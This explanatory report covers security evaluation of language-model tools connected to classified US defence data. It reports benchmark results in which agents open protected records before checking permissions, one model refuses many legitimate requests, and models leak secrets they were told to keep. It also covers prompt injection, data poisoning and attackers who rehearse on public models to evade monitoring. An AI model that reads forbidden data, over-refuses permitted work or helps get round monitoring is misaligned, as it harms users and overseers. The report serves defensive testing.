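# Security evaluation of AI tools connected to sensitive defence information

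## What are these tools, and how is the information behind them protected?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search, summarise and act on sensitive information. In a security evaluation, assessors check whether such a tool could expose that information, alter it or block users' access to it, either by accident or through a deliberate attack. A performance test, by contrast, measures how well the tool does its job under expected conditions. Most public documents on the subject are American, largely from the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The DoD offers language models to about three million people.

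Assessors have to examine the whole *AI tool*, which here means the system a user meets: the model plus its document store, connected software, interface and logs. The DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) similarly treats the computing infrastructure, the model and the data as parts of one system that needs protection throughout its life.

### One question, from sign-in to log

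A naval logistics analyst on a secret network might ask an AI tool which ports in the region could repair a damaged frigate this month. Designs vary, but a typical tool handles the question roughly as follows.

The analyst has already signed in with a smart card and a PIN. A directory lists the analyst's unit, clearance and the groups whose files they may open. The tool can follow the access rules only if those entries are correct and some component consults them.

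The next step is *retrieval*, in which the tool finds stored documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model as it answers. When the documents were added to the store, software split them into short passages and computed an *embedding* for each, a list of numbers that represents a text so that a computer can find similar texts. The tool now computes an embedding of the question and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, this is (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), and a result closer to 1 means a closer match. The tool keeps the few passages that match best, which in this case might be a harbour survey, a message about a broken dockyard crane and the frigate's damage report. The comparison doesn't take permissions into account,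 so a separate filter has to use labels stored with each passage to remove any that the analyst may not read.

The tool then combines the developers' standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question into one text, and the model generates its answer from that text. The filter is important because the model has no access list of its own to check, so once the damage report is in the text, any part of it can appear in the answer.

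Finally, the tool shows the answer, usually with links to the source documents, and logs who asked, when, which passages came up and what the model produced. Investigators need that log if something goes wrong, but it is also a new copy of sensitive material. Even the question alone is sensitive, since anyone who reads it learns that a frigate is damaged.

The information behind these tools can be extensive but fairly harmless. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon search engine, holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) announced in June that it was moving the search into GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Maven Smart System, the military's command software from Palantir, is a much harder case because it combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine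 Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

### When the tool can act

An *agent* is an AI tool that takes actions, such as opening files or sending messages, as well as answering. Suppose the analyst instead asks the tool to find a port that can repair the frigate and to request a berth. The model first outputs a structured request, perhaps to search the port surveys for dry docks above a certain length. Surrounding software runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The next request might be to open a spreadsheet, and the one after that to email a harbour master. The loop stops when the model produces a final report or the software reaches its limit on steps.

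This changes the assessor's job a good deal. The analyst chose the task, but the model's outputs determined which files the software opened, and the analyst may never find out which they were. Information can also leave by routes other than the analyst's screen. The email to the harbour master, for example, might give the frigate's draught and the nature of the damage. Much then depends on whose permissions the software uses for each step. If it uses the analyst's, it can reach what the analyst can reach. If it runs under its own account, with access broad enough to serve every user, only additional checks prevent a junior user from reaching the entire store.

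Sharing makes this harder. Staff can use Agent Designer, a feature of GenAI.mil, to build assistants that perform multi-step tasks and use various data sources, and can share them with a whole team, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. An officer could build an assistant from files she is allowed to read and share it with colleagues, some of whom are not allowed to read those files.

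Defence staff had made 100,000 agents by April 2026, according to the official count in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). But in September an official with access to the platform complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, "I can't build agents", and said that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. The most likely explanation is that most of the 100,000 are assistants with saved instructions and attached files, and that few can act on other systems. An assessor would need to find out which kind an agent is before deciding what to test.

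### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

US officials classify national security information by the harm its disclosure could cause. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), information is *confidential* if its disclosure could damage national security, *secret* if it could cause serious damage, and *top secret* if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Authors must also mark each portion of a classified document, so a single report may contain both secret and unclassified paragraphs. When software splits that report into passages, each passage must keep its marking for the filter to work.

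A *clearance* is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. *Need-to-know* is the rule that a cleared person may see information only if they need it for an assigned duty. The naval analyst may hold a top secret clearance and still not be allowed to read about submarine patrols, because the analyst's duties don't require it.

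Some information has additional access restrictions. Sensitive Compartmented Information concerns intelligence sources, methods and analysis, while special access programmes protect things such as particular weapons. Each person must be approved and briefed before gaining access to either kind. Other markings restrict access by nationality. NOFORN, for instance, bars release to foreign nationals, including allied officers who work on the same staff.

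*Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) ranks below classified information, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires agencies to protect it. Examples include export-controlled engineering drawings and many personnel records. A tool approved only for unclassified work may therefore hold a great deal that an adversary would like to read.

All of these rules depend on people labelling documents correctly, which they often fail to do. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that Air Force officials, in an August 2026 notice to industry, described outdated documentation, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. Even a filter that enforces labels perfectly will release secrets marked as unclassified and withhold over-classified documents from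 people who need them. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of AI-aided classification, using a system that the Air Force developed. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce labelling mistakes but might also produce them faster.

Wallin also noted that an adversary may work out something sensitive from scattered pieces that are each harmless. *Compilation* is the case in which separate items become more sensitive when put together, and the 2009 order lets officials classify the combination even if every item in it is unclassified. An AI tool that reads forty documents to write one paragraph can create such a combination. *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025), from Canada's defence department and armed forces (DND/CAF), similarly warns staff that malicious people could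 "connect the dots" between details typed into AI tools. DND/CAF allows Microsoft's Copilot for unclassified data only.

### Networks and impact levels

The US military keeps information of different sensitivity levels on separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, including CUI, and connects to the internet through controlled gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to secret and JWICS carries top secret intelligence, and neither connects directly to the internet. Data moves between networks through equipment that inspects it or lets it flow in only one direction, or someone carries it across under strict rules.

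Commercial AI models usually run in cloud data centres, so the department also grades cloud services by *impact level*, which determines what information each service may hold. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist, because the department merged them into levels 2 and 4.

| Impact level | Information the cloud may hold | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information outside the CUI rules | Internet |
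| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet |

Officials also refer to Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

An impact level describes where a tool runs. A cloud provider qualifies for Level 5 through measures such as controls on its staff and separation from other customers. These measures don't guarantee that a chatbot inside the cloud will withhold one employee's personnel file from a curious colleague. Each system also needs an authorisation to operate, which is an official's formal permission for it to run.

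### What protection means

American law divides information security into three objectives, and the DoD guide applies them to AI. *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can see the information. The logistics tool would breach confidentiality if a planner with no need to know the frigate's position asked about dockyard capacity and received a summary that included it.

*Integrity* means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information. Someone might edit the harbour survey so that a channel eight metres deep appears to be twelve. The tool would retrieve the survey and repeat the wrong depth, with a link to an apparently sound source, and a ship might run aground. An evaluation that tested only for leaks would miss this failure, because no secret has been disclosed.

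*Availability* means that people can get the information when they need it. If the document index fails hours before a convoy sails, staff who no longer keep their own port files will have no backup. The DoD guide treats confidentiality and integrity as the usual priorities, but adds that AI systems also have availability requirements because forces may depend on them for timely information during operations.

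How much protection a system needs depends on its mission, the information it handles and the harm a failure would do. Even when an AI tool draws on documents of modest sensitivity, its answers can be more sensitive than any of them. The guide recommends that system owners review a tool's output, at least each time they renew its authorisation, and consider whether the tool now belongs at a different impact level.

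### Deployment in late 2026

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, and all three are cleared for Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT went through months of security testing first (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

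The platform has spread quickly. DefenseScoop's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total number who have ever used the platform, so Mazol's figure was probably out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

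In May, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified Level 6 and Level 7 networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gave no dates for deployment, and in September Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes as yet to come. Some classified systems already used commercial models, however. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to remove it. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers, including all of the work in Maven. Maven kept its name and data when its model changed, so test results from the old model may not hold for the new one.

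Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth came with the war against Iran, in which Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. From 1 October the Marine Corps widened access again, and personnel in the units concerned can now get accounts on any network they already have permission to use. The system has unclassified, secret and top secret versions.

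That rule determines which version of Maven a marine may open, but not which records the marine should find there. Keeping a tool on an isolated network prevents some leaks. A model on SIPRNet cannot send a file to a website, and its supplier cannot quietly collect users' questions. But need-to-know still limits what each person on the network should see, and isolation does not enforce those limits. Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Air National Guard, had a top secret clearance and a job maintaining computer systems. In 2022 and 2023 he looked up intelligence unrelated to that job and posted it on the chat service Discord. He had to find the documents himself, without a tool that could search the whole store and summarise the results.

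## How does a security evaluation differ from a performance test?

A performance test measures how well a tool searches for information, an ability that helps honest analysts but would also have helped Teixeira. If the logistics tool correctly gives a planner the frigate's position, a performance tester marks the answer right, but a security assessor marks it as a leak if the planner had no need to know. Accuracy can make the leak worse, because whoever receives the information can rely on it.

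### What performance testers measure

The US Department of Defense tests new systems in two stages. While engineers are still building a system, developmental testers check whether it meets its technical requirements. Operational testers then check whether ordinary personnel can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on AI for the first stage, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) does so for the second.

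The manual defines three basic measures. *Accuracy* is the percentage of a model's predictions that are correct over a particular dataset. *Precision* is the share of its positive findings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real positives that it finds. For example, a model might search 1,000 satellite images for missile launchers, which appear in 20 of them. If it flags 25 images and 15 of those contain a launcher, its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its accuracy is 98.5%, because it also correctly leaves 970 images unflagged. A model that flagged nothing would find no launchers but would still be 98% accurate.

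Testers also need data that the developers haven't seen. Under the manual, developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth to themselves, and it shares no examples with the other three. This fourth dataset has to resemble real operations and include unfamiliar cases, and it may contain some erroneous inputs. Without it, developers could build a model that does well on the test and badly in the field, even if they didn't mean to.

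Under the manual, testers record how quickly the system responds, how much work it can handle and how often it does something it wasn't supposed to. They also check whether users can predict its actions and react when it does something unexpected.

*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) gives some results of this kind for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyses satellite imagery. Vice Admiral Whitworth was its director at the time. One system sorts 1,100 maritime messages a day, with 35% fewer data-entry errors. Another tracks the condition of ports and has cut data preparation time by 90%.

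NGA has also begun to accredit computer vision models, which identify objects in images. Whitworth told reporters that a wrong identification could force the United States to apologise, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). NGA (2024) described accreditation as an evaluation of a programme's methods for developing and testing its model, which makes it closer to an audit than to an exam. The agency had accredited two models by May 2025. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that a year later NGA was inviting companies to join a 90-day version of the process, and that accredited models would count as vetted for operational use.

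Whitworth promised that accreditation would be quick, "not like an onerous authority-to-operate", and that accredited models would have "security compliance". But a model that detects aircraft in photographs usually has no store of other people's documents to reveal, so its accreditation is a poor guide to the safety of a chatbot that has such a store.

The Department of Defense's operational testing manual, as issued in December 2024, doesn't apply to generative AI, though the department planned to extend it once test procedures had matured. A language model's answers are hard to score because they may be a page long and only partly right. Testers can ask experienced analysts to write representative questions and agree in advance on what a correct answer must contain. The analysts then mark the tool's answers and check that the documents it cites support them. To find out whether the tool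 is useful, testers can compare the speed and errors of analysts who have it with those of analysts who don't.

Measuring reliability requires asking each question several times, because a language model may answer differently each time. An accuracy of 95% on 300 questions could mean that the tool always answers the same 285 correctly and always fails on the other 15, or that it answers every question correctly 19 times in 20. Analysts could learn to avoid the 15 bad questions, but they could not predict random errors.

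### An average and a worst case

All of these measures are averages over the inputs that testers expect. In symbols, a performance score is roughly

Σ P(*x*) · *s*(*x*),

where *x* is an input, P(*x*) is how often it occurs in normal use and *s*(*x*) is the score for the tool's answer. A security assessor is more interested in

max *h*(*x*) for *x* in *A*,

where *A* is the set of inputs that an attacker could produce and *h*(*x*) is the harm that would result. An input that nobody would type in the course of normal work has a P(*x*) close to zero, so it barely affects the average. It may still be the input that does the most harm.

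NGA's port-tracking system, for example, draws on port websites and maritime periodicals as well as the agency's own sources. The 90% saving shows how well the system handles the pages those outside sources normally publish, but not what would happen if someone altered a port's website to make a blocked channel appear open.

Assessors can't calculate the maximum because there are far too many possible texts to try, so they search for harmful inputs, often with a *red team*, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that there is none, since another team might have succeeded with more time or better knowledge of the system. A finding of "no leaks" therefore means little unless the assessors also report how long the team worked, what access it had and what it knew.

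For some components, testers can check every case instead of searching for failures. The Department of Defense manual mentions combinatorial testing, which aims to cover every interaction between a system's input parameters. For example, a filter that compares a user's permissions with a document's label might handle four clearance levels, four markings and fifty access groups, with each document assigned to one group and each user either in that group or outside it. That makes 1,600 cases, which a script could run in minutes. A language model accepts any text, so testers can only sample its behaviour. This is a strong reason to put access rules in ordinary software rather than in the model's instructions.

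### What 300 tests can show

Suppose testers give a tool 300 representative tasks and it completes 285 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.95 × 0.05/300), or about 1.26 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 2.5 points either way, so the tool's true accuracy on tasks like these is probably between 92.5% and 97.5%. That range is narrow enough for most decisions about whether to use the tool.

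Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to extract restricted information, and all of them fail. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is zero. The same formula would also give a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of every attempt failing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

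For 300 attempts without a leak, the rule gives a leak rate of 1%. A tool that leaks once in a hundred attempts would pass this test about one time in twenty. The table shows the result for tests of other sizes, and what it would mean if an attacker then made 100 attempts.

| Test attempts, all without a leak | Highest leak rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one leak in 100 further attempts at that rate |
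|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The last column is calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)^100, which for a 1% leak rate is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The 300 trials gave quite a good estimate of accuracy but left the leak rate very uncertain. An analyst would hardly notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94%, but a leak rate of 1% instead of zero means that a patient attacker will probably get something.

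Ordinary use can also produce rare failures, without any attacker. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million or so regular users asked one question a day, and one answer in 100,000 gave someone information they weren't allowed to see, there would be five leaks a day. To show that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000, testers would need to ask about 300,000 questions without a leak. Few teams could write that many by hand, let alone check the answers, so testers would have to automate most of the writing and marking.

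### Repeated attempts and attackers who learn

A risk assessment can go wrong just because it doesn't specify how many attempts it covers. Under the Department of Defense's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, assessors score each risk by its probability and consequence. The lowest probability band, "very unlikely", runs from roughly 0 to 20%. In one example, a risk with extreme consequences scores 12 if it is likely and 4 if it is very unlikely. The guide's sample threshold requires, among other things, that every risk score below 6.

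Suppose a tool has a 1% chance of leaking on each attempt, and a leak would have extreme consequences. An assessor who considers a single attempt will call a leak very unlikely and score it 4, which is under the threshold. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one leak is 63%, so an assessor will call it likely and score it 12. The guide doesn't specify a number of attempts or a period of time, so assessors have to choose one and write it down.

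Even 63% is too low if the attacker can learn. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attackers change their approach after each failure. For example, the wording of a refusal may reveal that a document exists, and a partial answer may suggest what to ask next. Suppose, for illustration, that each failure raises the chance of success on the next attempt by 0.1 percentage points, from 1% on the first to about 11% on the hundredth. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 99.8%. The attacker reaches a 95% chance of at least one success after 68 attempts, compared with 299 for an attacker who doesn't learn. An attacker who finds a working method can also reuse or share it, so the average success rate from the test no longer applies.

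The test attempts may not be independent either. A red team might produce its 300 attempts by writing thirty versions of each of ten ideas. If the versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made ten observations. Ten clean results are compatible with a leak rate as high as 26%. Reports should therefore give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of attempts.

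However, a user on a monitored military network can't attack a tool indefinitely. If defenders notice 5% of failed attempts and immediately lock the attacker out, an attacker with a constant 1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before the lockout. Monitoring can greatly reduce the risk, but assessors can count on it only if they have tested it too. If staff take a day to read an alert, the attacker has a day to keep trying. Attackers may also be able to practise on a public version of the same commercial model, where the defenders won't see them, and then make only a few attempts on the real system.

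### Who is responsible for which result

The Pentagon divides security evaluation and performance testing between different offices. The July 2025 cybersecurity guide from its Chief Information Officer sets no performance expectations for AI systems. For those, it refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and to guidance from individual parts of the department. *Authorising officials*, who formally accept a system's security risk and permit its use, are not responsible for how well the model performs, but they should consider its performance metrics when they decide.

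The toolkit is a set of online assessments that help project teams identify risks and assign responsibility for dealing with them. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes it as a "minimum viable product", with a list of more than 70 software tools, most of them open-source. A version for generative AI followed in December 2024. It adds 33 tools and a guide to help teams decide whether they need generative AI, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

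These documents don't set a required level of accuracy, however. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* leaves specific metrics and thresholds to each project, on the grounds that the project has the expertise to choose them, and says later versions will include more guidance on benchmarks. The security guide defers to the toolkit, and the operational testing manual excludes generative AI, so the project team largely has to decide what level of performance is good enough for a language model. The DoD guide has no universal pass mark for security either, but an official outside the project must review the evidence and accept any remaining risk.

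Other documents follow the same division. CDAO's *Risk Management*, a checklist for organisations preparing to use AI, has questions about cybersecurity risks, incident response and the name of the authorising official, but none about accuracy. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* recounts that in August 2025 the department moved CDAO under its under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary already oversaw developmental testing, so the move brought two of the groups concerned with performance closer together, but it left the cybersecurity guide with the Chief Information Officer.

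Separate specialists are useful because someone who can tell whether a summary of submarine movements is correct may know nothing about access controls, and the reverse is equally likely. Separation also makes it harder for a project team that wants its tool in service to play down a security problem. But an authorising official has to decide whether a tool's benefits justify its risks, and needs good evidence about both. Under the guide, the model's test results go into the same package of evidence as its security assessment, which helps only if both sets of results describe the same tool.

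Older testing rules brought security evaluations and performance tests closer together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity testing during operational tests to include representative users and a realistic environment. These can include network defenders, the help desk and other systems that exchange information with the one under test. The 2024 manual continues in this direction for the kinds of AI it covers, requiring tests of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and of attempts to deceive the model or extract information.

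### Measuring both on the same configuration

Performance and security affect each other directly. A falsified harbour survey makes the tool's answers less accurate, even though the model works as before. For some tools, a single error can be a failure of both performance and security. For example, when the Pentagon's AI-aided classification system wrongly labels a secret document as unclassified, it has made a performance error and the document may leak.

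Safeguards can also make a tool less useful. A filter that blocks doubtful requests will block some legitimate ones, and defences against *prompt injection* (text placed where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction) can make a tool worse at ordinary tasks. Precision and recall are a convenient way to measure this trade-off. Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the tool refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that are correct. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are for information that the user may not have. A tool that refuses every request leaks nothing, so its recall is 100%, but it is useless and its precision is only 2%. A tool that answers every request makes the right decision 98% of the time, but it releases the restricted information in all 20 cases.

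Separate teams can easily miss the trade-off between security and performance if they test different settings. For example, a tool with a light filter might answer 95% of analysts' questions correctly and leak in 9 of 300 attacks. With a strict filter, it might leak in none of them but answer only 70% of the questions. If the performance team tested the light filter and the security team tested the strict one, the authorising official would read about a tool with 95% accuracy and no leaks, although neither setting achieves both.

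Both teams should therefore test one configuration and record it in detail: the version of the model, its standing instructions, the documents it can search, the filter settings, the connected software and the permissions of the test users. Under the DoD guide, if security scans turn up serious problems, data scientists must retest the model after the repairs to check that it still works properly. It is just as important to repeat the security tests after a change meant to improve performance. A developer might reword the standing instructions to make the tool more helpful and also make it more likely to reveal restricted material. The guide calls for vulnerability scans whenever a team adds a new model, but those scans look for known software flaws and probably wouldn't detect that kind of change.

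Testers can also measure both in a single experiment. They could ask the logistics tool 300 questions about ports, first with genuine surveys in its store and then with a few surveys that the red team has altered. The first run gives the tool's normal accuracy. The second shows how much the attack reduces it, and because the questions are the same in both runs, even a fairly small drop will be noticeable. If the testers then add a safeguard and repeat both runs, they can see how much damage it prevents and how many correct answers it loses.

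Suppliers' frequent model updates create a practical difficulty because each one produces a new configuration to test. Testers can rerun most of the performance questions automatically, and the Department of Defense manual calls for as much automation as possible. They can also store attacks and replay them. In a CDAO exercise on language models for military medicine, more than 200 participants found over 800 vulnerabilities, and the department expected to turn the results into benchmark datasets, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). Replaying old attacks can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But developers can train a model to resist a fixed list of attacks, so each important update also needs testing by people who are free to invent new ones.

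## Can the tool show people information they are not allowed to see?

An AI tool can leak secrets even when nobody is attacking it, such as when the logistics tool shows a planner where the frigate is. The usual standards for judging such a leak predate language models by decades.

### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE wrote a mathematical model for the US Air Force that describes access to classified files. In the model, each person and each file has a label made up of a level (such as secret) and a set of compartments. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments.

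Under the first Bell-LaPadula rule, "no reading up", a person may read a file only if the person's label dominates the file's. Under the second, "no writing down", a person or program working with information at one level may write only to files whose labels dominate that level. Without it, a program could copy a top secret file into a secret folder, and people with secret clearances could then open the copy without breaking the first rule.

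An AI tool constantly copies information from the passages it reads to screens, logs and caches. Under the rules, an answer's classification must be at least as high as that of every passage in the model's input, and the answer must belong to all of their compartments, because nobody can be sure which passages affected the wording. If a logistics tool uses a secret passage from a submarine compartment and a top secret passage from no compartment, its answer is top secret and belongs to the submarine compartment. A reader therefore needs top secret clearance and access to that compartment.

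*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, uses the Bell-LaPadula rules because it is mainly meant to prevent disclosure. These rules don't protect integrity, so they would let someone with a low clearance write a false harbour survey into a more highly classified file. *enclawed* leaves the Biba model, which deals with integrity, for future work.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter standard, *non-interference*, in 1982. It requires that a user's view does not depend at all on data above that user's access. Let *T*(*u*, *q*, *D*) be everything that user *u* can observe after asking question *q* of a tool with document store *D*. The tool satisfies non-interference if

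*T*(*u*, *q*, *D*) = *T*(*u*, *q*, *D*′)

for every question and every two stores *D* and *D*′ that differ only in documents *u* may not read. Because a model's answers vary at random, the two sides must have the same probability distribution, not necessarily the same text.

This standard covers leaks that contain no forbidden text. A reply of "I can't discuss the submarine visit" reveals to the planner that there is one. A slow response can also reveal the visit if the delay comes from documents the planner can't read.

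Few tools could meet the standard completely. *PACE* (2026), which describes a way to control agents' actions, allows a small difference between the two distributions and uses non-interference only as a point of comparison. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small programming language for agents that tracks the label of each piece of data, and shows that a result depends only on inputs with the same label or a lower one. However, this guarantee does not cover whether a program finishes, which an observer might notice.

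### How leaks happen without an attacker

Some tools search through a single account that can open every document. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested this on a simulated company whose finance, engineering and legal departments each had 100 documents in a shared store. They asked 300 questions as users from one department seeking another department's documents. The search returned at least one forbidden passage for 98–100% of the questions when there was no permission check, and for none when it checked the user's own rights. Staff doing normal work would cause fewer leaks, because few of their questions would be about forbidden material.

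Agents may also open a record before establishing that the user has a right to it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether an agent with broad access can work out what a particular user may have. Each of its 100 tasks has two versions with the same request. A record somewhere in the company's systems makes the request legitimate in one version and forbidden in the other. To pass, an agent must do the work in the legitimate version and avoid both taking forbidden actions and reading forbidden information in the other.

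The best of 11 models, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but they failed in different ways. Astra refused 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Neon opened protected records in 34.3% of the forbidden versions, then correctly refused to act every time. A tester who checked only Neon's actions would have missed these reads, which had already put the protected text in the model's input. Across all the models, premature reads of this kind made up 78.3% of violations in the forbidden versions.

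Zhao and Lin also gave four models a checklist of permissions to confirm, without saying whether the user had them. The checklist raised the models' success rates on a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2%. The models could apply the rules but often failed to look for them in time. Earlier trials with models influenced which of the original 100 tasks Zhao and Lin kept, so the percentages don't predict error rates in a real office. The measured error rates are still far too high for an agent's judgement to be the only safeguard, and Zhao and Lin recommend using that judgement only in addition to technical controls.

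Software can also lose permissions when it prepares documents for search. Each passage in the index carries its own copy of the file's restrictions, and those copies go out of date. If submarine staff close a file to a liaison officer on Monday and the index next refreshes on Friday, the tool will keep giving him the file until then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a change of policy may require new labels on every passage. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) criticise the common practice of storing embeddings and permissions in separate databases, which can become inconsistent. In their test on 50,000 documents, a single database that enforced the permissions itself eliminated leaks between customers.

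To save time and money, some tools store answers in a cache and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. If the tool compares only the questions and not the users' access rights, a planner may receive an answer written for an admiral. Giving each user a separate cache would prevent this, but *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) points out that the tool would then call the model more often and store many near-duplicates. A cheaper option is to share each cache only among users with identical access rights and clear it when permissions change.

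Model servers also cache partly processed text, and a fast response may reveal that someone else recently sent the same words. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) advises providers that need isolation to separate these caches by trust domain. On a military network, that could mean a separate cache for each compartment.

An assistant with long-term memory can learn something in one conversation and use it in another. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) gives each remembered item a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. A summary of several items gets only the names on every list. If Ana, Ben and Cho heard one fact and Ben, Cho and Dev heard another, only Ben and Cho may see a summary of both. In 10,000 simulated histories, a search without these lists put forbidden items into 82% of the model's inputs, while a search with them put none into 200,000 inputs.

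This is much the same as the Bell-LaPadula treatment of summaries, and it has the same drawback. Restrictions accumulate, so after a year of summaries based on other summaries, hardly anyone is allowed to read the useful ones. Under Liu's rules, an authorised person can open an item to more people, but anything later derived from that item doesn't inherit the permission. A tool that produces summaries with no markings avoids this build-up, but once someone pastes a summary into an email, a filter can't identify its source.

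*Fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing model further on their own documents, removes the documents' labels. Training adjusts a huge number of values inside the model, and no filter can pick out the ones that came from a submarine report. Even if nobody can recover the training text word for word, the model may answer questions from it. Under Bell-LaPadula, the whole model takes on the highest level and all the compartments of its training documents, so only people with access to all of those documents may use it.

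In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make one model respect different users' access rights by adjusting its internal activity to match the user's permissions. This reduced violations by up to 86.5%. With that reduction, a model that originally broke the rules in 20% of cases would still break them in 2.7%.

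Telling the model to obey the rules doesn't guarantee that it will. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) reports a small test in which models wrote database queries for users who could see only certain rows. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.15% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 25.97%. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write a story. A second model could often tell which of two stories came from the model given that secret, partly because the first model had avoided the subject. The effect disappeared in short pieces such as jokes, but a long intelligence summary is more like a story.

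### Where to put the filter

The safest time to check permissions is before or during the search, so that the search covers only passages the user may read. If the labels and the user's identity are correct, the model never receives a forbidden passage from the store, so it can't repeat one. Arceo and Narsing found that the check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, far less than the time the model took to answer.

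Developers often find it easier to search everything and then remove forbidden passages before they reach the model. This can prevent direct leaks too, but it works badly when most of the store is off limits, because the best matches may all be forbidden. When Arceo and Narsing filtered this way, the tool found all five of the best permitted passages in a store of 100, but only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000. A team that sees its tool return almost nothing will be tempted to loosen the filter.

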